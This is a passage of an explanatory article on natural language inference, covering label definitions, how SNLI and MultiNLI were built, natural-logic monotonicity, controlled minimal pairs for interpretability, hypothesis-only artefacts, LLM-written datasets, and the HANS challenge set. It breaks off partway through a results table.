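# Controlled natural language inference pairs in interpretability research, and their limits

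## The inference task and what a controlled pair is

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The answer is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Computational linguists have long used the task, also called recognizing textual entailment, to measure how well software handles meaning. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a language model between its input and its output. They use NLI by changing one thing in an example, such as adding a "not" or replacing a noun with a more general one, and measuring how the model's answer and internal states change.

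### Three labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that premise, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. An *item* consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a *gold label*, which is the label the dataset counts as correct.

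Logic offers a sharper definition. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, give one in terms of possible worlds, the situations in which a sentence is true. Write $W(P)$ for the worlds where the premise holds and $W(H)$ for those where the hypothesis holds. Then:

- entailment: $W(P) \subseteq W(H)$
- contradiction: $W(P) \cap W(H) = \varnothing$
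- neutral: every other case

By that standard the couch sentence contradicts nothing, since two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit indoors. It becomes a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same animals at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Assuming a single event makes a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch, but without that assumption only sweeping universal claims contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by tying both sentences to a single photograph, which makes it natural to read them as describing one scene. NLI labels therefore depend partly on a convention,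 and anyone who writes new pairs has to choose one again.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, holds 570,152 items. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a photo's caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Because workers wrote each sentence to fit a requested label, the three labels are equally common, but the wording can contain clues to the label. For about a tenth of the items, four more workers chose a label, and the gold label is the one with at least three of the five votes, counting the original label as one. All five votes agreed on 58% of these items, and no label reached three votes on 2%. The other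 nine tenths keep the label that the prompt requested.

Captions describe visible scenes in short, literal sentences, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to fill this gap. Its 433,000 items have premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The collection procedure was the same as SNLI's, except that the instructions for non-fiction referred to "the situation or event in the line" instead of a photo. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so researchers can also test a model on genres it wasn't trained on.

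SNLI and MultiNLI are of little use for studying one change at a time. Williams and colleagues found that only 1.6% of hypotheses in SNLI and 1.2% in MultiNLI differ from their premise by the addition, substitution or shuffling of a single word. People who write a new sentence usually change several things at once. For example, MultiNLI pairs the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with the contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", which adds a subject, a negation and a time phrase, and drops "that way". If a model gets this item right, we can't tell which of the changes it responded to, so researchers who want controlled pairs have to make them.

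### Word relations and the contexts around them

To make a controlled pair, a researcher needs to know which label a given change should produce. Natural logic, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, supplies rules for this. It works directly on the words of a sentence, without first translating them into formulas. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) treats an expression as a set ("crow" is the set of all crows) and sorts pairs of expressions into seven relations. A sentence stands for the set of worlds in which it is true, so the same relations hold between sentences and map onto the three labels.

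| Relation of x to y | In terms of sets | Example (x, y) | Label if it holds between premise x and hypothesis y |
|---|---|---|---|
| same meaning (equivalence) | x and y are identical | couch, sofa | entailment |
| y is more general (forward entailment) | x lies inside y | crow, bird | entailment |
| y is more specific (reverse entailment) | y lies inside x | European, French | neutral |
| exact opposites (negation) | no overlap, nothing left over | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
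| mutually exclusive (alternation) | no overlap, something left over | cat, dog | contradiction |
| jointly exhaustive (cover) | overlap, nothing left over | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| unrelated (independence) | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

"Unrelated" has a purely logical sense here. *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014) uses turtle and pet as its example. The two words share a topic, but some turtles are pets and others are not, so neither word implies or rules out the other.

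Most antonyms are mutually exclusive but not exact opposites, though they are easy to mistake for them. Soup can't be both hot and cold, but it can be lukewarm, which is neither. Adding "not" produces an exact opposite, because there is no third option between "did sleep" and "didn't sleep".

The same relation between two words can produce different entailments between sentences, depending on the context around the words. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) describes a context $p$ as a sentence with a gap, such as "I ate some ___ for breakfast." Filling the gap with $a$ gives the premise $p(a)$, and filling it with $b$ gives the hypothesis $p(b)$. When $b$ is more general than $a$, an *upward monotone* context makes $p(a)$ entail $p(b)$, so "I ate some apples for breakfast" entails "I ate some fruit for breakfast."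 In a *downward monotone* context, $p(b)$ entails $p(a)$ instead.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, illustrate the reversal with *dance* and *move*. All dancing is movement, so the set of dancers $D$ lies inside the set of movers $M$, and "She danced" entails "She moved." The word "not" replaces each set with its complement, which is everyone outside it, and complements reverse inclusion:

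$$D \subseteq M \;\Rightarrow\; M^{c} \subseteq D^{c}$$

Anyone who does not move does not dance, so "She did not move" entails "She did not dance." The label is neutral in the other direction, because a woman who did not dance may still have moved, for example by going for a walk.

Many other words have this effect. "Every" is downward monotone for the noun that follows it and upward monotone for the verb, so *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) derives both "every semanticist swims" and "every linguist moves" from "every linguist swims." Two reversals cancel out. In MacCartney and Manning's example, "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because pants are a kind of clothes, "without" reverses the relation, and "nobody" reverses it back. A system that flipped its answer once on finding any negative word would get this wrong. Some contexts allow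 no inference in either direction. For example, "most humans talk" neither entails nor is entailed by "most animals talk."

When a hypothesis differs from its premise in several ways, the relations have to be chained, and chaining loses information. If x excludes y and y excludes z, then x and z might be the same thing, exclude each other, or merely overlap. MacCartney and Manning find that 17 of the 49 ways to chain two relations don't give a single answer, and that a chain of randomly chosen relations carries no information after about five links on average. With a single change, no chaining is needed, because one word relation and one context determine the gold label.

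### Two designs called a minimal pair

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two expressions that differ in exactly one respect. In NLI research, the term covers two designs that support different measurements.

In an *edit within an item*, the premise and hypothesis of one item differ by a single change. Geiger and colleagues built their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), this way. One premise is "The three children are not holding plants" and its hypothesis is "The three children are not holding flowers", with the gold label entailment. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to neutral. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) applies the design to negation, so a premise and hypothesis that share their content differ at most by the negation operator. The model receives both versions in one input, and the change between them is the relation it has to judge.

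A *minimal pair of items* consists of two whole items that differ by a single change. Aljaafari and colleagues combine the premise "The company hired three new engineers last month" first with "The company hired new engineers" (entailment) and then with "The company did not hire new engineers" (contradiction). Both hypotheses also omit "three" and "last month", but this doesn't confound the comparison because the two items share the omission. The researcher runs the model on each item and subtracts its internal state on the unedited item from its state on the edited one. The resulting *activation difference* should reflect the edit and little else.

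The same subtraction works on text unrelated to inference. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) averages such differences between affirmative and negated sentences in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese to isolate a signal for negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares prompts that differ only by an inserted negation word.

One dataset can serve both designs. Deleting "not" from both sentences of the plants-and-flowers item changes its label from entailment to neutral. The premise and hypothesis within each version still differ by an edit, and the two versions form a minimal pair of items, though the deletion changes the premise as well as the hypothesis.

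### One label, several computations

Even if a model labels all such items correctly, its accuracy does not show which computation produced the answers. Aljaafari and colleagues illustrate this with the premise "The engineer completed the project." Both "The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project" contradict it, at least if all three sentences concern the same project at the same time. The first negates the verb and the second replaces it with an antonym. These two kinds of change are called *semantic operations*. Training that rewards the right label rewards "contradiction" in both cases, and does not directly require the model to distinguish between the operations.

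Natural logic gives a reason to think it matters whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of contradiction, because they behave differently inside a longer sentence. "The soup is hot" contradicts "The soup is cold," but adding "not" to both removes the contradiction, since lukewarm soup makes both negated sentences true. Exact opposites still contradict each other when negated, as "not human" and "not nonhuman" do. A model that encoded only that two phrases contradict each other, and not in which way, would lack the information to get both cases right.

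A model can answer correctly without using meaning. It could output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" and be right on many items. Geiger and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a model might memorise, for each pair of nouns, which label applies with "not" and which applies without it. Such a model would pass any test whose noun pairs had all occurred in training, without ever computing that flowers are plants. The central question for research with controlled pairs is how to distinguish such a model from one that works out the relation between the words and then adjusts it to the context.

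### Reading, replacing and adding

A model's answers alone don't settle that question, so researchers also look inside the model. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each of many layers, a transformer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are its internal states.

*Reading* a state means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from it, for instance whether the hypothesis contains the more general noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Replacing* means overwriting part of the state on one input with the state from another input, and checking whether the output changes as a proposed computation predicts. *Adding*, or steering, means taking a direction $v$, such as the average activation difference for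 negation, and adding a multiple of it to the state $h$ while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If the answer shifts from entailment to contradiction, the direction can influence the output, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on it for unaltered inputs.

This work uses two types of transformer. BERT is an *encoder*, in which each token's state depends on the text on both sides of it. Its developers trained it to fill in masked words and to recognise whether one sentence follows another. NLI researchers then *fine-tune* it, continuing its training on labelled items until it outputs the labels itself. A *decoder-only* model, the type behind current chat assistants, predicts the next token, and each token's state depends only on that token and the text before it. Aljaafari and colleagues use four small decoder-only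 models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) without fine-tuning them on NLI. They present each item as a prompt and take the label word with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer.

A finding about a fine-tuned BERT partly reflects the dataset used to fine-tune it. A decoder-only model without fine-tuning has no such dataset, but its answers can depend on how the researcher words the prompt. The two models also differ in which tokens they attend to, and this affects what researchers can detect by subtracting one pair member's activations from the other's. A decoder-only model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so if the premise comes first and stays fixed, its states are identical whichever hypothesis follows, and every activation difference arises at the first changed word or later. BERT attends in both directions, so changing a word in the hypothesis can alter the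 state of every token, including those in the premise.

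## Predicting the label without the premise

Researchers often fine-tune a model on SNLI or MultiNLI before they study how it draws inferences. In 2018, three research groups independently found that a classifier can predict many of SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone, even though each label is supposed to describe how two sentences relate. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit requested labels, and their writing habits left patterns that hint at those labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) named these patterns *annotation artefacts*.

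### The hypothesis-only test

The test is one case of a general method, the partial-input baseline, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break into steps. For NLI they come to this:

1. Delete the premise from every item in the training set and the test set, and keep the hypothesis and the gold label.
2. Train a new classifier on the shortened training items.
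3. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test items.
4. Compare this with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always answering with the most common label.

A new classifier has to be trained because a model trained on sentence pairs may behave erratically when it receives only one sentence, and its errors would then be weak evidence about the data.

Write $p(y)$ for the share of items with label $y$, and $p(y \mid h)$ for the probability of that label given the hypothesis $h$. The best possible hypothesis-only classifier always picks the most probable label for the hypothesis in front of it, so its expected accuracy is

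$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\max_y p(y \mid h)\right] \;\geq\; \max_y p(y)$$

The right-hand side is the majority-class baseline. If hypotheses carry no information about labels, then $p(y \mid h) = p(y)$ for every hypothesis and the two sides are equal. So a score clearly above the baseline means that the hypotheses carry information about labels. Memorisation can't explain such a score if the test hypotheses are new to the classifier.

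### Telltale words in SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set with the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other genres.

| Test set | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
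| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. This is somewhat too strong, because random guessing already gets a third of the items right. Suppose that artefacts reveal the label for a share $k$ of the items, and that the fastText classifier, which sees only the hypothesis, guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/3$, and solving for $k$ gives about 0.5 for SNLI and 0.3 for MultiNLI, which is still a large part of both datasets.

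The words that predict each label suggest how the workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably wrote in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". For neutral hypotheses, workers added plausible details that the caption doesn't mention, so "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" and clauses of purpose point to neutral. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never". They also contain "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

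Some of these habits may come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers an example about two dogs in a field, with "animals outdoors" in the entailed hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed the workers. Length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

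To find out whether ordinary NLI models exploit these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had misclassified. They then tested three models they had trained on complete items. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

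"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that NLI models rely heavily on artefacts. Their lower accuracy on hard items fits that reading, but the easy items may also contain easier inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". The hard items are those that fastText misclassified from the hypothesis alone, so a model that used only the same clues would do very badly on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have taken a good deal from the premise, which counts against the strongest version of the claim.

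*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) split SNLI items more sharply, using patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed. An item is easy if it contains patterns that each occur with the gold label more than 80% of the time in training, and hard if all its patterns are associated with other labels. One hard item has the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The word "no" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral, but the gold label is entailment. BERT scored 98.2% on the easy items and 71.2% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type, had a smaller gap, scoring 98.9% and 75.8%.

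### Scoring a word's link to a label

Gururangan and colleagues found their telltale words with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

In the simplest version, $p(w, y)$ is the share of all hypotheses that contain the word $w$ and have the label $y$, $p(w)$ is the share that contain the word, and $p(y)$ is the share with the label. If word and label are independent, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative if less often.

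The counts in the following table are invented. They describe an imaginary dataset of 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label.

| Word (invented counts) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest PMI | Highest PMI after adding 100 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 10 | 20 | 570 | 1.05 (contradiction) | 0.80 |
| outdoors | 640 | 80 | 80 | 0.88 (entailment) | 0.70 |
| wearing | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
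| accordion | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 (contradiction) | 0.02 |

For "nobody" and contradiction, $p(w, y) = 570/30{,}000 = 0.019$, $p(w) = 600/30{,}000 = 0.02$ and $p(y) = 1/3$. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \ln \frac{0.019}{0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \ln 2.85 \approx 1.05$$

The same word has a PMI of $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$ with entailment.

"Accordion" gets the highest score in the table, but it appears in only three sentences, so the score could easily be due to chance. Gururangan and colleagues guard against this by adding 100 to every count before they compute the PMI. The count for "accordion" becomes 103 out of 303, barely more than a third, and its score falls almost to zero. The count for "nobody" becomes 670 out of 900, which is still a strong association.

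A word with high PMI may contribute little to a classifier's accuracy. In the invented data, a rule that labels every hypothesis containing "nobody" a contradiction gets 570 of those 600 items right, while guessing would get about 200. The gain of 370 items is only 1.2% of the dataset. In real datasets, each telltale word is also fairly rare, and a high hypothesis-only score comes from many of them together.

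### Ten datasets compared

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network that takes word order into account. They sorted the datasets by origin. In *elicited* data, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In *judged* data, people labelled pairs that software or fixed rules had put together. In *recast* data, researchers automatically converted data from other language tasks. The table gives accuracy on the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set.

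| Dataset | Origin | Subject | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | photo captions | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | elicited | ten genres | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | recast | properties of participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | judged | school science questions | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | judged | how likely one event makes another | 57.3% | 62.6% |
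| FN+ | recast | paraphrases of single words | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| ADD-1 | judged | added or removed adjectives | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | judged | sentence composition | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | four captions as one premise | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | recast | what a pronoun refers to | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result, 80.6%, from systems that could use both sentences. The gain was largest on SNLI, and the gain on MultiNLI was only slightly smaller than on SPR. The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are what one would expect if writing hypotheses to fit a label is a main source of artefacts. But nobody wrote the SPR and FN+ hypotheses that way, so the gains on those datasets must have other causes.

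Each hypothesis in FN+ is its premise with one word replaced. "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the framework works" (entailed) or "That is the way the system creations" (not entailed). Few single words in FN+ predict the label, but grammaticality does. Poliak and colleagues sampled hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed. A program that makes controlled pairs by swapping words can introduce the same artefact if its swaps produce ungrammatical sentences more often for one label than for another.

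In SPR, the classifier seems to have learned something about the world. It correctly accepted the claim that some experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was, which a person could also do without a premise. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish this kind of knowledge from accidental patterns in the hypothesis's wording. Poliak and colleagues still recommend knowing which items a model can answer from the hypothesis alone, since those items don't test inference.

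The four datasets without a gain may still contain clues. In ADD-1, 85% of the items share a label. A word that raised the probability of the other label from 15% to 45% would be highly informative, but it would not change the best guess, so accuracy would stay the same.

### What the score leaves open

Feng and colleagues argue that a low score can hide even a trivial artefact, and they built a dataset to prove it. They add one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis of each SNLI item, chosen so that only the combination identifies the label:

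| Code word in premise | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

The last three columns give the code word in the hypothesis. Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither the premise's code word nor the hypothesis's is enough to predict the label. A model that receives both can predict it from the pair of code words without understanding either sentence.

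They also looked for artefacts of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that received only hypotheses scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the premise's last noun, it scored 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items it had failed. In one of these items, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in SNLI's captions tend to smile.

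Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader, so they count the whole gain as artefact. But in their second example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", so a reader could sensibly infer a toy train and answer "entailment". Some of the 15% is probably ordinary inference from part of the premise. The logical point still holds, because the code-word dataset establishes it without relying on SNLI. Artefacts that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share, need separate tests.

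Even if a classifier scores high using only the hypothesis, a model trained on both sentences might learn to use both. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and any clue in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong one. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she walks the ox through a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

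Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on complete SNLI items. It scored 91% on the normal test set and about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have failed nearly all the edited items, so RoBERTa did use the premise. It was right 90% of the time when they turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% of the time when they turned a neutral item into an entailment. Their description of its accuracy as consistently above 70% therefore doesn't hold for every kind of edit. Clues to "neutral" may be especially hard to override, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 items per kind of edit and the two annotators sometimes disagreed.

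In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace the hand-written edits with random swaps. They take an item that a model labels entailment or contradiction, exchange its premise for one from another item, and check whether the label changes. Two unrelated sentences should almost always be neutral, so if the label stays the same, the model probably did not use the premise. They call the share of labels that change the model's *attentiveness*.

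On MultiNLI, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82% across twelve fine-tuned models, so even the most attentive model kept its answer on almost a fifth of the swapped items. Attentiveness was between 97% and 100% on RTE, a smaller dataset where hypothesis-only classifiers gain only about ten points over the majority class. But strong clues didn't always come with low attentiveness. In reading comprehension, attentiveness stayed above 95%, even though a classifier can also do well there without the passage or the question.

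A model that relied on word overlap would pass the test, because two random sentences share few words. The test also doesn't work on SNLI, where the convention is that both sentences describe the same scene. Under that convention, two random captions about "a man" often contradict each other instead of being neutral. When Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped SNLI items, "neutral" was correct for only 70%.

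Gururangan and colleagues were right that the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI contain strong clues to the label, and nothing in the later work contradicts this. Their conclusion about models was partly right. Models trained on these datasets use the premise for most items but rely on the hypothesis alone for a sizeable minority, in proportions that vary with the model and the dataset. These proportions can only be measured by experimenting on the model itself, changing the premise and observing the answer.

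Models that have not been fine-tuned can also neglect the premise. GPT-3 had an attentiveness of 93% on MultiNLI when its prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. With three examples, one for each label, its attentiveness fell to 66%, although its accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI items during training. Whatever the cause, adding examples to a prompt to raise accuracy may make a model less sensitive to the premise.

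### Hypotheses written by language models

Many researchers now generate their data with language models. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this avoids artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each set, a fine-tuned BERT and a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from single words.

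The artefacts were stronger in the model-written hypotheses than in the human data. Naive Bayes scored 64% on SNLI, 80% on Mistral's hypotheses, 85% on Llama's and 92% on GPT-4's. The table gives the accuracy of the BERT classifiers, including on data from sources they were not trained on.

| Training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
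| SNLI (human) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every classifier trained on one writer's hypotheses did far better than chance on every other writer's, so the writers share habits. A classifier trained on human hypotheses even did better on GPT-4's than on the human ones. GPT-4 seems to follow the crowd workers' strategies more uniformly than the workers did.

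All the writers use general words for entailment, add motives or relationships for neutral, and choose an activity that rules out the one in the premise for contradiction. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) limited Naive Bayes to the ten most informative words. It still scored above 60% on each model-written set but barely beat the majority class on SNLI.

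Checking the labels doesn't catch the artefact, because it appears only in the statistics of the whole set and an individual item can still be correct. Proebsting and Poliak inspected 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 93% for SNLI.

Those generators date from 2023, and the researchers used their output unfiltered. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.2, write items about Southeast Asian cultures under rules against known artefacts: hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not simply add "not", and neutral hypotheses could not contain words like "might". They also rejected every item that a word-based classifier or DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI encoder, labelled correctly. Only 492 of 23,712 candidates passed the first round, and GPT-5.2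 rewrote the rest for further rounds.

Chomphooyod and colleagues report hypothesis-only scores between 21 and 29, below the 33 expected from guessing, and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because they prompted two existing language models instead of training a classifier on the hypotheses. Neither model could therefore learn patterns specific to this dataset. They also measured weighted F1, which is lower when a model gives the same answer too often. With three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" because it had no premise would score about 17.

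A cruder check by Chomphooyod and colleagues suggests the opposite. It ranks hypotheses by length, labels the longest entailed and the shortest neutral, and scored 39 on the dataset's normal part and 54 on its hard part. They attribute the higher score to a surplus of entailments in the hard part, which may account for much of it. How well the rules worked will remain unclear until someone trains a classifier on these hypotheses.

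### Filtering and balancing

Removing artefacts from an existing dataset is difficult because each deletion changes the remaining statistics. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all contradictions that contain "no" would make the word a clue to the entailment and neutral labels instead.

Liu and colleagues tested filtering by removing every SNLI training item that contained a pattern linked to one label more than 80% of the time, which left 67% of the data, and retraining an older NLI model called ESIM. Its accuracy on their hard items rose from 68.2% to 70.9%, while its overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 67.9% on the hard items, so the improvement came from removing those particular items. The filtered model was still 21 points less accurate on hard items than on easy ones.

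Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each clue across the labels instead of deleting it. This is more practical for controlled pairs, because banning the addition of "not" or the swap of a general noun for a more specific one, as in SEA-NLI, would rule out edits that researchers want to study. If a premise reports that a company hired new engineers, it entails the hypothesis "The company hired new engineers" and contradicts "The company did not hire new engineers". In a dataset of only such pairs, "not" would always occur with contradiction, and a hypothesis-only classifier would score 100%. Pairing the same hypotheses with the premise "The company hired nobody last month" reverses both labels, if the sentences concern the same month. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction, so a hypothesis-only classifier can only guess.

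## Shortcuts exposed by challenge sets

Balancing a dataset stops a classifier from predicting labels from the hypothesis alone, but a model can still follow a crude rule that uses both sentences. Consider the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." A model may answer "entailment" because it has worked out who paid whom, or because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it contains the same words but no longer entails the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap will still answer "entailment", while one that works out who paid whom will not.

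The word-matching rule is a *shortcut*, a rule based on surface features that gives correct answers on common data and wrong ones elsewhere. A *challenge set* consists of test items built to distinguish a shortcut from the intended reasoning.

### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

Let $f$ be the intended rule, which always gives the gold label, and $g$ the shortcut. The error rate of $g$ on any test set is the share of items on which the two rules disagree:

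$$1 - \mathrm{acc}(g) = P\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big)$$

If $f$ and $g$ disagree on only a tiny share of examples, a high score doesn't show which rule a model follows. On a set containing only examples where they disagree, $f$ scores 100% and $g$ scores 0%.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the items among MultiNLI's 392,702 training items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label is entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in only 261. A model that predicted entailment for all of these items and got every other item right would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

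Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these 133 by keeping the shortcut and learning one exception for negation.

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems (HANS) around three shortcuts, which they call the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic.

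| Heuristic | Rule | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule wrongly predicts entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

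Each heuristic has five templates whose hypotheses are entailed and five whose hypotheses are not. One subsequence template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Another subsequence template drops an adjective, so "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" entails "Professors mentioned the lawyer". A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times.

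HANS uses several controls to rule out other explanations for errors. Any noun in the core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject of any verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible, as it could with "The book read the student." When an item depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in each relevant pattern in MultiNLI's training data. HANS also merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", because the difference is often unclear in these items. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

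McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN combines phrases along a grammatical tree, and BERT is a pretrained transformer. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Random guessing on HANS would score 50.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
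|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
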